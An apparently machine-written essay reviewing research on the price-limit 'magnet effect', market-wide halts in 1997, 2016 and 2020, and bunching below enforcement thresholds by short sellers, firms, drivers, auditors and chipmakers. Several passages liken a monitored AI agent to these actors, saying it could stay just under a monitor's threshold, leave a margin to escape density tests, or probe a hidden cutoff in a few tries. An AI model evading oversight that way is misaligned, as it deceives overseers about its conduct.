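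A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a set price. Arak and Cook (1997) studied US Treasury bond futures from 1980 to 1987 on mornings after a large overnight price change. If a contract opened close to its limit, the price had moved there while the market was closed, so traders' fear of the limit during the day could not have caused the move. Sifat and Mohamad report in their survey that prices then tended to reverse, and that the reversal depended on how close they were to the limit. The limit seemed to repel prices mildly. Hall and Kofman (2001) later found a similar effect in five agricultural futures.

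One possible reason is that futures traders can often make nearly the same trade elsewhere. Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) found no magnet effect in futures on Japan's Nikkei share index, which traded in both Osaka and Singapore. According to Du and colleagues, Berkman and Steenbeek attributed this to the close links between the two markets. Options, which give their holder the right to buy or sell at a set price, can also substitute for futures. In *The Puzzle of Privately-imposed Price Limits*, Reiffen and Buyuksahin (2010) found that when three US commodity futures reached their limits, much of the trading moved to options, whose prices then accurately predicted the next day's futures price.

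But futures traders may not always be able to use options to get around a limit. *Are price limits cooling off agricultural futures markets?* found that options trading fell when futures reached their limits, and that option prices poorly reflected the futures' true value. If so, at least some futures traders should fear being locked in as much as shareholders do.

Dealers could also move futures prices toward a limit even if sellers don't panic, according to an argument by Margulis (1991) described in Sifat and Mohamad's survey. Dealers normally buy from the public and resell soon afterward, but a dealer who buys just above the lower limit may be unable to resell that day. To make up for that risk, the dealer offers a lower price, closer to the limit. Suppose the limit is $5.00 and the last trade was at $5.04. A dealer who would normally bid $5.03 may bid only $5.00, and the next seller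 who wants to get out immediately will sell at the limit.

Fontinelle and Janzen (2020), in *Ex-ante and Ex-post Effects of Price Limits in Commodity Futures Markets*, adapted Brogaard and Roshak's method to wheat futures. They counted a price change of at least 25 cents as extreme. Futures in Chicago, Kansas City and Minneapolis had daily limits, while those in Paris did not, and the operator of the Chicago and Kansas City markets had reset its limits every six months since 2014. Fontinelle and Janzen found that tighter limits made extreme moves slightly less likely, which they took as evidence that traders held back. Once an extreme move had happened, tighter limits made the price more likely to reach the limit, which they took as evidence of a magnet effect.

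The second finding could arise without a magnet effect. A price that has moved 25 cents is only 5 cents from a 30-cent limit but 35 cents from a 60-cent limit, so it will reach the tighter one more often even if traders ignore both. The first finding may also have another cause. The exchange sets the limit at about 7 percent of the recent wheat price, so limits are tight when wheat is cheap. A 25-cent move is then a larger percentage change, so it would probably be rarer anyway. The comparison with Paris should remove some of this bias, because the world price of wheat affects all four markets.

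### Twenty-one studies out of thirty-three

Sifat and Mohamad's survey lists 33 empirical studies, of which 21 report a magnet effect. Sorting the studies by data, market and method shows how much each factor might explain the difference in their results.

| Group | Studies | Report a magnet effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data from within the day | 21 | 14 (67%) |
| End-of-day data | 12 | 7 (58%) |
| Shares and share indexes | 28 | 19 (68%) |
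| Futures and commodities | 5 | 2 (40%) |
| Event studies | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Logit models | 5 | 4 (80%) |
| Mainland China | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| All other places | 24 | 17 (71%) |

Studies with intraday data report a magnet effect, in which the price is pulled toward its limit, only slightly more often than studies with daily data. Intraday data should be better for detecting the effect, because daily data give little information about how fast a price was moving near its limit. In futures, however, two of the three studies with daily data found the effect, and neither of the two with intraday data did.

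Method also explains little of the difference in findings. Event studies, which compare trading before and after a limit hit or similar event, report a magnet effect about as often as the studies overall. Studies using logit models report the effect more often, but there are only five of them. The one that doesn't report it is the 2018 Chinese study that adapted the model from Taiwan.

The gap between futures and shares is larger and has a plausible explanation, but it could still be due to chance, since five studies picked at random from the 33 would include two or fewer positive ones about a quarter of the time. The length of the interruption does not fully explain the split between markets, because the survey lists positive results for London and Nasdaq, where trading stops only briefly, alongside the negative ones for Spain and Germany.

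Counting the studies also overstates how much they agree, because the survey marks each one "yes" or "no" even when traders reacted in both directions. Sifat and Mohamad's 2018 study of Malaysia is a "yes", although traders backed away in some cases. Hautsch and Horvath's is also a "yes", although some traders resisted the price movement. The survey discusses Brogaard and Roshak's finding that traders held back, but leaves it off the list.

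The 33 results are also not independent. Four concern Taiwanese stocks and nine concern mainland China, often over overlapping years. Studies that examine prices before limit hits without a suitable comparison can all show acceleration because of the same bias, so adding more of them would not make the conclusion more reliable.

The choice of comparison probably matters more than the frequency of the data. Kim and colleagues, Brogaard and Roshak, and Hautsch and Horvath all compared prices under a rule with prices without it, and even their results differ.

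## Price records from market-wide halts in 1997, 2016 and 2020

Researchers have tens of thousands of cases of single-stock limits to study, but market-wide halts occurred on only five days in the US between 1988 and 2020, and on two days in China. Because averages over so few days mean little, they have instead examined the minutes before each halt to see who sold, who canceled orders and how fast prices fell.

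### How the US thresholds changed

The first US rule for market-wide halts measured falls in points of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group traced how the rule has changed since then.

| Year | Index | First threshold | Second threshold | Third threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 points (12%): 1 hour | 400 points (19%): 2 hours | None |
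| 1996 | Dow | 250 points (4.5%): 30 minutes | 400 points (7%): 1 hour | None |
| 1997 | Dow | 350 points (5.4%): 30 minutes | 550 points (8.5%): 1 hour | None |
| 1998 | Dow | 10%: up to 1 hour | 20%: up to 2 hours, or the rest of the day | 30%: rest of the day |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of the day |

A threshold set in points becomes tighter as prices rise. The Dow more than doubled between 1988 and 1996, so a 250-point fall became less than half as large in percentage terms. The exchanges raised the thresholds in early 1997, but the Dow kept climbing. When the rule first stopped trading, on October 27, 1997, a fall of 350 points was only 4.54 percent. According to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945.

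The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds and set them much further away. In the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 percent and recovered within minutes without reaching the 10 percent threshold, so the exchanges tightened the rule again, lowering the threshold to 7 percent. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC proposed going back to 10 percent, citing evidence that selling in China had intensified as prices neared a 7 percent threshold. The exchanges kept the US threshold at 7 percent.

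### New York, October 27, 1997

The Dow had fallen 350 points by 2:36 p.m. as investors worried that turmoil in Asia would hurt US company profits. The fall triggered a half-hour halt, and trading resumed at 3:06. By 3:30 the Dow was down 550 points, which triggered a one-hour halt. Only half an hour of trading remained, so the market closed for the day. Traders therefore approached two thresholds that afternoon, one that would stop trading for 30 minutes and another that would end the session.

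Goldstein and Kavajecz (2000), in *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, studied the first approach, using orders for 100 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. They compared three half-hours. In the one that ended at 1:29 p.m., the Dow was well short of the threshold. In the next, it came within 6 points of it and turned back. The last ended in the halt. Because the Dow came close to the threshold in two of the half-hours but only one ended in a halt, the comparison partly avoids the selection problem that affects studies of price limits.

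If the threshold made traders hurry, signs of haste should appear at the end of both close approaches but not in the earlier half-hour. The only sign that clearly fit this pattern was that traders canceled unusually large limit orders to buy (standing offers to buy at a set price) in the last nine minutes of both close approaches. Orders to sell at any price also became more numerous in those minutes, but they had increased similarly at 1:20 p.m., and the average sell order was larger in the earlier half-hour. Sellers priced their offers aggressively in all three periods.

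Goldstein and Kavajecz concluded that the evidence was consistent with a magnet effect but hard to distinguish from what happens in any busy, falling market. The exchange supplied their data, and Goldstein started the work while he was a visiting scholar there.

SEC staff interviewed traders at the twelve most active brokerage firms and the three most active mutual fund groups. Several firms said that their customers, especially those who had been buying earlier, pulled back as the first halt approached. Only a few said that institutions had tried to sell faster. Trading volume did not surge. Firms that used quantitative models to trade baskets of stocks reported no change in their selling, because the models did not account for halts and nobody could modify them in time. These firms resembled the simulated traders in Mizuta and Yagi's model, who ignore an approaching halt.

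By contrast, almost every firm told the SEC staff that the second threshold had a strong magnet effect. The prices of S&P 500 stocks fell 0.10 percent a minute after the reopening, compared with 0.03 percent a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt. Goldstein and Kavajecz left the approach to the second threshold out of their test, but their data show that sellers were, on average, placing limit orders below the best quoted selling price. They attribute this to sellers competing for the few buyers who remained.

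However, prices did not clearly fall faster as they neared the second threshold. The steepest declines came at around 3:12, 3:14, 3:24 and 3:25 p.m., and the fall slowed just before 3:30. The traders' testimony is also limited because they gave it after the event and many of them disliked halts on principle. They couldn't say whether people had feared the threshold itself or the early end to the session. The SEC staff concluded only that the second threshold "may have had" a magnet effect.

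The contrast between the two approaches fits the theory that traders rush when a halt would stop them from trading for a long time. Traders in Ackert and colleagues' laboratory markets also reported hurrying before a closure but not before a short halt. The exchanges later made early closures much less likely.

### China's four days with a halt rule

China's CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, fell 45 percent between June and August 2015. Regulators responded with a market-wide rule that took effect on January 1, 2016. If the index moved 5 percent up or down from the previous close, trading in stocks and index futures would stop for 15 minutes. A 7 percent move would close both markets for the day.

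*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues) describes the four trading days that the rule lasted. On January 4, the first day, the index was down 5 percent at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index was down 7 percent. On January 7 it reached the first threshold at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening, and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The stock market had lost more than 10 percent in four days, and regulators suspended the rule from January 8.

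The speed of the second fall on each day appears to support a magnet effect strongly, but some of it may be prices catching up with news that arrived during the halt. Traders on January 7 did have a good reason to rush, because three days earlier they had seen the first halt lead to a closure within minutes. A rough way to allow for the news is to average the fall between the two thresholds over all the minutes between them, including the halt.

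| Day | Fall per minute before the first halt | Fall per minute after the reopening | Fall per minute between the thresholds, including the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, October 27, 1997 | 0.03% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| China, January 4, 2016 | 0.04% | 0.33% | 0.10% |
| China, January 7, 2016 | 0.42% | About 2% | 0.13% |

By this measure, the fall sped up slightly in New York, more than doubled in pace in China on January 4 and slowed there on January 7. The Chinese figures before the first halt include any drop at the opening, so they may overstate how fast prices fell during trading. The one-minute plunge on January 7 could be prices adjusting to bad news from the 15-minute halt. This explanation works less well for New York, where most stocks reopened without a large excess of sell orders.

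Jian and colleagues did not test these second falls. They left out everything after the first halt on each day, which gave them 624 minutes of trading in index futures, and asked how trading changed as the CSI 300 neared the 5 percent threshold. They looked for a magnet effect in three forms:

- **Trend.** The chance that the futures price would fall in the next minute stayed at about 50 percent, even when the index was within 1 percentage point of the threshold.
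- **Volatility.** Ordinary price swings did not grow significantly.
- **Jumps.** A jump is a price change too large for the market's recent volatility to explain. The main futures contract jumped in 10 of the 624 minutes, or 1.6 percent of them. Each percentage point that the index moved toward the threshold raised the chance of a jump in the next minute by about 1.2 percentage points.

Trading volume also rose near the threshold, while the quantity of waiting orders did not change significantly. Jian and colleagues inferred that more people wanted to trade at once, not that those on the other side had withdrawn. In New York in 1997, by contrast, the clearest sign was that buyers canceled their orders.

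Jian and colleagues' negative result for volatility is only weak evidence against Chen and colleagues' model, which predicts a burst of volatility near the threshold. Jian and colleagues measured volatility in each minute using that minute and the 59 before it, and removed the influence of jumps. On January 7 the first halt came only 12 minutes after the opening, so the measurements before it came mostly from the previous day's trading. A burst near the threshold would hardly have changed them.

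The positive result for jumps has a different weakness, since it comes from a model with 15 explanatory variables and only 10 jumps in the main contract. Jian and colleagues checked it against five trading days in June 2015, when there was no halt rule but the index fell more than 5 percent on two days. They measured the distance to an imaginary 5 percent threshold and found that it had no significant effect on jumps.

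| Futures contract | With the rule, January 2016 | Without the rule, June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| CSI 300 | −10.9 (significant) | −4.9 |
| CSI 500 | −6.0 (significant) | −0.4 |
| SSE 50 | −2.3 | −4.5 |

The comparison is weaker evidence for a magnet effect than the labels suggest. The estimate for the CSI 300 contract is significant in only one of the two periods, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large between the two estimates about one time in four. For the SSE 50 contract, the estimate was larger without the rule. The evidence looks more consistent for downward jumps alone, which became more likely near the threshold in all three contracts, though Jian and colleagues had to loosen their definition of a jump to find enough of them. The corresponding author works at the research institute of the Shenzhen Stock Exchange, one of the exchanges that had to apply the rule.

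Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, were more critical of the halts on the same two days. They found that the halts delayed price adjustment to news and contributed to volatility and speculation. They also linked the magnet effect near the thresholds to differences in what traders knew and to imbalances between buyers and sellers. Their evidence of delay does not itself show a magnet effect, because a halt can delay price adjustment even if nobody rushed to trade before it.

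Chinese traders don't rush to trade before every circuit breaker. Wan and colleagues found that, on the same exchanges, daily limits on single stocks slowed prices as they approached those limits, especially in falling markets. One possible reason is that investors who can't sell a stock that has hit its limit can raise cash by selling another, whereas a market-wide halt stops all sales.

### Four halts in March 2020

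In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the S&P 500 fell past the 7 percent threshold on four days and came close on a fifth.

| Date | Time the index was down 7% | Trading time before the halt | Lowest point of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 4 minutes 13 seconds | −8.01% |
| March 11 | Never | No halt | −6.07% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 5 minutes 44 seconds | −9.58% |
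| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 1 second | −12.18% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 3 hours 26 minutes | −9.83% |

Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after less than ten minutes of trading across all three days. Much of each decline had happened overnight, when S&P 500 futures fell to their own 5 percent limit. That limit also kept traders from using the futures price to tell whether stocks would open down more than 7 percent. CME, the futures exchange, widened the limit to 7 percent in October 2020.

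Those few minutes are also hard to interpret. The S&P 500 reflects each stock's new price only once that stock opens, so when prices have dropped overnight, the index keeps falling as more stocks start trading. On March 16 it crossed the threshold before most of its stocks had finished their opening auctions. The index could therefore fall quickly toward 7 percent even if nobody was rushing to sell. March 18 was the only day with a long approach to the threshold. The market rose at first, began to fall at about 10:45 a.m. and took more than two hours to reach the threshold.

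The MWCB Working Group concluded that the evidence did not support a magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent, and drew no conclusion about 20 percent because it lacked data. It noted that the index kept falling after each halt and reached its low at a different level each day, apparently unrelated to either threshold. On March 11, the index rebounded after falling 6.07 percent.

The lows after the halts are poor evidence about whether a magnet effect exists, because such an effect makes a price more likely to reach a threshold but does not make it stop there. The March 16 low, a fall of 12.18 percent, is also poor evidence that the 13 percent threshold had no magnet effect, because the index probably reached that low after 3:25 p.m., when the threshold no longer applied. The index fell through the last 35 minutes of that day and closed down 12 percent.

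The reversal on March 11 is more relevant. The Dow had also turned back just short of a threshold in the early afternoon of October 27, 1997, and in May 2010. These reversals show that any magnet effect does not always lead to a halt, but it could still make one more likely. If a threshold raised the chance of a halt from 60 to 75 percent, for example, a quarter of the approaches would still end without one.

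The MWCB Working Group's data on orders are better evidence. For most types of stock, traders were offering to buy or sell about as many shares at the best available prices in the minutes before the March 18 halt as they were in January. If people had been fleeing the market, these quantities should have shrunk.

The group had an interest in the outcome. Its members were the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, and its advisers came from large trading and investment firms such as Citadel Securities and BlackRock. The group was evaluating the exchanges' own rule and recommended making it permanent without changes.

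The World Federation of Exchanges, a global industry group, has a similar interest. Its researchers used detailed records of trades and quotes from March 2020 and found that traders tended to trade less aggressively right before the halts, which they took as evidence against a magnet effect. They also found that returns stabilized and selling pressure eased after trading resumed.

The sample consisted of stocks at the bottom of the S&P 500 and stocks just outside it. Unlike the large informed traders in Subrahmanyam's 1997 model, traders in these stocks are very unlikely to have been trying to prevent a halt, because even the stocks inside the index have little weight in it. They may have been unsure what price they would get or preferred to wait for the reopening auction.

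### Volatile futures and cautious shareholders

Chen and colleagues found signs of a magnet effect in futures on the S&P 500. According to Vereckey, they used records of individual trades from 2013 to 2020 and calculated how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As this distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose and returns skewed further toward large falls, as their model predicts. The increase in volatility was steepest close to the threshold.

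This finding can be true even if shareholders held back in March 2020. Traders who want to get out quickly often use futures instead of stocks. SEC staff thought sellers did this after the first halt in 1997 because futures orders executed faster, and that stock prices followed futures prices down. If the same happened in 2020, futures trading would have become heavier while trading in smaller S&P 500 stocks became more cautious.

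Holding back can also make prices more volatile. Suppose buyers are ready to buy 1,000 shares at each one-cent step. A sale of 5,000 shares will push the price down five steps. If half the buyers at each step withdraw to wait for the halt, the same sale will push it down ten. The price then falls faster as it nears the threshold, although nobody is selling more than before. The same behavior would appear as caution in a study of how aggressively people trade and as a magnet effect in a study of volatility.

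The turn on March 11 does not contradict the futures market results either, because the wider price swings in Chen and colleagues' model can also move a price back up.

The three findings are compatible but not necessarily equally well supported. The futures test is hard to interpret because the market approaches a threshold by falling, and falling markets tend to become more volatile even without a halt rule. The sample also contains very little trading near a threshold. Since the present rules for single stocks took effect, the MWCB Working Group counted only five days on which the S&P 500 fell by 6 percent or more, all between March 9 and March 18, 2020. The steep rise in volatility close to the threshold must therefore depend heavily on those eight trading days, when investors had many other reasons to be nervous. Vereckey also quotes Chen as seeing "no obvious signs of market dysfunction"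 as prices approached the thresholds that month.

Newer cases, such as the Korea Exchange's halt in July 2026, may help. The US rule also allows a natural test without a halt. When the 7 percent threshold lapses at 3:25 p.m., an index that is down 5 percent goes from 2 percentage points away from the nearest threshold to 15. If fear of a halt is making the market more volatile, volatility should drop then. Because trading picks up toward the close, a researcher would have to compare these afternoons with ordinary ones, and with afternoons of equally large declines before 2012, when the first threshold was 10 percent and lapsed at 2:30 p.m.

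## Traders, firms and drivers just below enforcement thresholds

Hedge funds decide how many shares to sell short, firms decide what revenue to report, and drivers decide how fast to go. Each controls the variable that triggers enforcement, as a monitored AI agent largely does, unlike a small shareholder facing a trading halt. The models therefore predict bunching just below the threshold. Enforcement records also contain thousands of cases near a single threshold.

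### Measuring the excess and the gap

Researchers have to estimate how many firms would have reported revenue of €5.95 million if the tax office treated all firms alike. As a World Bank blog post explains, they sort all the firms into narrow revenue bands, leave out the bands near the threshold, and fit a smooth curve to the rest. They then extend the curve across the omitted bands to get the expected number of firms in each.

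Suppose a tax office supervises every firm with revenue above €6 million more closely, and the fitted curve falls by 10 firms per band.

| Revenue (millions of euros) | Firms expected | Firms reporting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 to 5.9 | 220 | 230 | +10 |
| 5.9 to 6.0 | 210 | 290 | +80 |
| 6.0 to 6.1 | 200 | 130 | −70 |
| 6.1 to 6.2 | 190 | 170 | −20 |

The 90 extra firms below the threshold match the 90 missing above it. The curve predicted 390 firms in the two upper bands, so 23 percent of them have moved down. This share can't be calculated from the excess alone, because the excess would also be 90 if every firm up to €45,000 above the threshold, and no others, had moved down, though that range would then be empty.

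All of these numbers depend on the curve. If firms just under €6 million were unusually common for an unrelated reason, a smooth curve would miss this and the investigator would count the extra firms as bunching. The World Bank post mentions the criticism that the method relies on an unacknowledged assumption about the shape of the distribution. Economists developed the method to study taxes, but *Bunching* (Kleven 2016) finds that it is spreading to many other fields. Researchers may know less about what the distribution should look like in those fields.

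A density test asks only whether the number of cases changes abruptly at the threshold. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proposed a version with two steps. The investigator first counts cases in very narrow bands, none of which straddles the threshold. The second step smooths the counts on each side separately, giving the most weight to the bands closest to the threshold. This produces two estimates of the distribution's height at the threshold, f₊ from above and f₋ from below, and the size of the break is

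θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

If the estimated heights in the tax example are 130 and 290, θ is about −0.8. Without a break, θ would be close to zero. The test checks whether θ is farther from zero than chance would explain.

McCrary applied the test to elections to the US House of Representatives and found no break at 50 percent in the Democratic share of the vote, as expected if candidates cannot control the result precisely. McCrary also tested House votes on bills and found strong evidence of manipulation. Representatives vote in public and deal with each other repeatedly, so they can trade votes and see who keeps a promise.

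The test can miss manipulation that goes in both directions. In one of McCrary's examples, students who fail an exam must attend summer school. Teachers lower the scores of some students whom summer school would help, and raise the scores of an equal number whom it would harm. The numbers on each side of the pass mark stay the same, so the distribution has no break there. The test can also miss those who leave themselves a margin, as an AI agent might if it can't predict its score exactly.

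### Round numbers

Cases can cluster at a number even when no rule applies there. In *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019) found many more wages at round numbers than at nearby amounts. Their data came from administrative records and online labor markets, so survey respondents rounding their answers did not cause the pattern. Since most legal thresholds are round numbers, part of a cluster at €6 million could arise without any rule.

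The location of the gap helps distinguish avoidance from rounding. In the wage data, the missing cases came about equally from both sides of the round number. A firm avoiding supervision has a reason to move down from €6.1 million but not to move up from €5.9 million, so avoidance should leave a gap only above the threshold. Investigators can also look for similar clusters at €5 million and €7 million, or in years before the rule existed. These checks don't help if another rule, such as a different reporting requirement, takes effect at the same threshold in the same year.

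### Short sellers who avoid publicity

Since November 2012, the European Union has required investors to tell the regulator when they have sold short at least 0.2 percent of a company's shares. At 0.5 percent, the investor's name and the size of the position become public the next trading day. Because regulators hold records of positions on both sides of the public threshold, researchers can see who stays just below it.

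*Flying under the radar* (Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic, 2021) used these records to study German stocks. The number of positions falls steadily as positions get larger, with no obvious excess between 0.4 and 0.5 percent. But this count combines investors whose positions have never been public with investors who have less to hide because they previously held a larger, public position in the same stock.

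The avoidance became visible when Jank and colleagues, in a 2016 draft, separated positions that were at their highest level so far from positions that had once been higher. The band from 0.4 to 0.5 percent contained 17.0 percent of the first group and 8.6 percent of the second.

The draft also followed positions over time to test whether investors stop adding to a position just below the threshold and hold it there for longer, as they would if they wanted to stay hidden. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, repeated this test on a larger scale in its *Report on Trends, Risks and Vulnerabilities* (2018), which covers 210,341 reported positions in 19 countries.

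| Measure | 0.3 to 0.4% | 0.4 to 0.5% | 0.5 to 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next change is an increase: Germany, positions at their highest so far | 42.3% | 33.8% | 51.4% |
| Next change is an increase: Germany, all positions | 39.1% | 35.4% | 40.8% |
| Next change is an increase: EU, all positions | 40% | 36% | 44% |
| Average stay: Germany, positions at their highest so far | 21.3 trading days | 26.0 trading days | 16.7 trading days |
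| Average stay: EU, positions at their highest so far | 30 days | 35 days | 25 days |

The midpoint of the neighboring bands is a rough estimate of what to expect without the threshold. German investors approaching the threshold for the first time made 28 percent fewer increases than this estimate. Among all positions, the shortfall was only 11 percent in Germany and 14 percent across the EU, so most investors who wanted a larger position took one and accepted the publicity. ESMA found no obvious clustering in the plain count, even with much narrower bands, so that count alone would not have shown that some investors were avoiding the threshold.

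The minority who did avoid publicity seem to follow a fixed policy. On an average day, an investor had about a 2 percent chance of moving a position into a higher band. For investors with no public filings of any kind, being just below the threshold was associated with a further drop of 1.6 percentage points in that chance. The stock itself mattered much less. *Short selling below the radar*, a summary by Jank and colleagues, concludes that investors decide about publicity as a matter of principle, not case by case. The final version of the study attributes their secrecy to fear that competitors will copy profitable strategies, and finds no evidence that they worry about higher fees for borrowing shares.

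Counting investors instead of positions gives another estimate of how many responded. In the draft, 16.1 percent of short sellers peaked in the band just below the threshold, compared with 14.6 percent one band lower and 5.4 percent one band higher. A smooth decline would put about 10 percent in that band, so roughly 6 percent of all short sellers seem to have stopped there because of the rule. This estimate is probably high, because the rule also kept some investors out of the band above, which lowered the 10 percent figure.

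These investors really did hold back, since the rule counts options and other derivatives as well as borrowed shares, and an investor can't stay under 0.5 percent by placing the same bet in another form. Stocks in which a secretive investor stayed just below the threshold went on to return about 1 percent a month less than standard measures of risk would predict. Jank and colleagues found no significant effect when they repeated the test with imaginary thresholds. They infer that the rule, which was meant to make short selling more transparent, delayed the effect of bad news on prices because well-informed investors sold less than they wanted to.

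### Spanish firms below €6 million

A special unit of Spain's tax authority supervises firms that report more than €6 million in revenue. These firms face more frequent audits and have to supply more information. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that firms bunch just below €6 million.

In a 2013 draft, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez used financial statements from nearly every Spanish firm between 1999 and 2007 to estimate how much firms would cut their reported revenue to stay below €6 million. The largest firm willing to do so would otherwise have reported nearly €6.5 million, and it cut that figure by up to 7.5 percent. The estimate does not measure the share of firms that did this. If every firm in that range had, almost none would have reported between €6 million and €6.5 million, but many of the taxpayers in Kleven and Waseem's study did not respond to their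 notches.

Bunching alone can't show whether these firms sold less or only reported less. But it was stronger in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail, which is a clue to the firms' motives. When a manufacturer sells to a retailer, both firms record the sale, and an inspector can compare their books. A café's cash sales leave fewer records, so closer inspection reveals little more. A manufacturer that is hiding something therefore has more to fear from closer supervision than a café does.

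Bunching was greater where sales left a stronger paper trail, which suggests that many of the firms wanted to protect some form of tax evasion. Firms merely avoiding extra paperwork would have less reason to bunch in this pattern. The ease of hiding sales can't explain it either, because sales are easiest to hide where the paper trail is thin. The firms did not necessarily all hide revenue, since a firm could also turn down real orders to keep inspectors from finding other irregularities.

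Bunching was also stronger during the boom from 1999 to 2007 than during the recession from 2008 to 2011, although the threshold stayed the same. One possible reason is that fewer firms were growing toward €6 million when sales were falling. An estimate from one period may therefore be a poor guide to how many firms will respond in another.

### Drivers and stepped fines

German speeding penalties rise in steps. Suppose the penalty is a €120 fine at 40 km/h over the limit, and a €160 fine plus a one-month driving ban at 41 km/h over. A driver who slowed from 41 to 40 km/h over would avoid the ban and pay €40 less, while slowing from 38 to 35 km/h over would not reduce the penalty.

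Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel (2017), in *Bunching on the Autobahn*, looked for responses to these steps in more than 150,000 speeding tickets and 290,000 traffic-monitoring measurements. Tickets cover only drivers whom the police caught, so the monitoring data helps to show how traffic moved more generally. A survey indicated that German drivers know the steps well, but bunching below them was modest.

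Drivers may care about fines and still respond weakly to the threshold, because it is hard to hold a speed to within 1 km/h in traffic and speedometers tend to show more than the true speed. Also, if a driver expects a camera on only 1 trip in 100, the expected saving from staying below the threshold falls from €40 to 40 cents, plus a small chance of avoiding the ban. A monitor that scores every action of an AI system would not reduce the expected penalty in this way.

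Any bunching probably reflected slower driving, because a driver can lower a radar reading only by slowing down. But someone who slows down to 40 km/h over the limit is still speeding, and has no financial reason to slow down further unless doing so gets them under the next threshold.

Officials in a suburb of Prague ticketed only drivers who exceeded the speed limit by at least 14 km/h, and never announced this cutoff. Radar records show no excess of cars just below that speed. A ticket gave drivers some information about the cutoff, and those who received one reduced their average speed by about 3 percent. Most of the drivers who stopped speeding slowed to just below the official limit rather than just below the cutoff.

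Learning the cutoff precisely would have been expensive for drivers. A driver who gets a ticket for going 20 km/h too fast knows only that the cutoff is no higher than 20, and has to risk more fines to narrow it down. The ticket also arrives some time after the trip. An AI agent that learns within seconds whether an action has gone through could search much faster, as in the example where an agent found a hidden threshold in six tries.

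### Pollution readings from auditors the plants paid

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. The evaluation organization 3ie (2019) reports that some auditors systematically underreported pollution and that their readings tended to cluster just below the legal limit.

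In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared auditors' reports with independent measurements. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59 percent did. Even if all the reported violations were genuine, at least 52 of every 59 violating plants, or 88 percent, passed the audit. This response is far stronger than that of the short sellers or drivers, but almost none of it reflects cleaner air, since changing a reported number costs much less than changing a factory.

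Auditors could have written down any number, so it is less obvious why they invented readings so close to the limit. Perhaps a very low reading from a visibly dirty plant would have looked suspicious. Whatever the reason, the cluster was a warning sign that the regulator could have found without taking new measurements.

Duflo and colleagues then tested a remedy in a two-year field experiment. They assigned auditors to one group of plants at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other technicians recheck some of the readings. The limit did not change. These auditors reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that were over the limit. The plants in this group also reduced their emissions.

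The same threshold that led to false readings under one system therefore led to less pollution under another, because plants that could no longer rely on a favorable reading had a reason to lower their actual levels.

### Air pollution on days without a measurement

The US Clean Air Act lets many air quality monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule that officials and factories can know in advance. The monitors' readings help determine whether an area meets federal standards.

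Suppose the standard is 10 units and a city's pollution is normally 12. If the city cuts pollution to 9 on the one day in six when the monitor runs, its official average is 9 and it passes, even though its true average is 11.5.

In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data, which cover days with and without monitoring and do not feed into the official readings. Air quality in monitored areas was significantly worse on days without monitoring. Weekly patterns in traffic or work cannot easily explain this, because the six-day monitoring cycle falls on a different day of the week each time.

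The difference came from a temporary drop in pollution on monitored days. The drop was larger when pollution was high and a city was at greater risk of violating the standard, as one would expect if the threshold was the reason. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments were involved. Such warnings could lower pollution for a day by persuading people to drive less.

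Many places showed little sign of this behavior. The American Economic Association's summary of Zou's county-level results describes significant differences of varying size in a number of regions. These are differences in average pollution, so they do not show what share of polluters responded. A small difference could come from a few factories cutting back sharply or from many drivers each making one fewer trip.

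Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, the people who responded did make the air cleaner, but only while it was being measured. The monitor's readings were accurate for the monitored days but misleading about the five unmonitored days in between.

### Chips designed to fall under an export threshold

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. One criterion was a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had disclosed that earlier restrictions put $400 million of quarterly sales to China at risk, according to Fortune (2023).

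Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100. Tech Monitor reported that the A800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100. Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the threshold. The company later made the H800, a similar version of its next chip, the H100. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) notes that Nvidia and other companies reduced the data rate of their China-specific chips without changing the chips' peak processing performance.

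The A800's data rate was a third below the threshold, so an investigator who looked only for chips at 590 gigabytes per second would have missed Nvidia's response. Nvidia actually reduced the data rate, rather than misreporting it. But the US government cared about the data rate only because it affects how well large numbers of chips can train AI models together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the export rules, believed that the new chips could still provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

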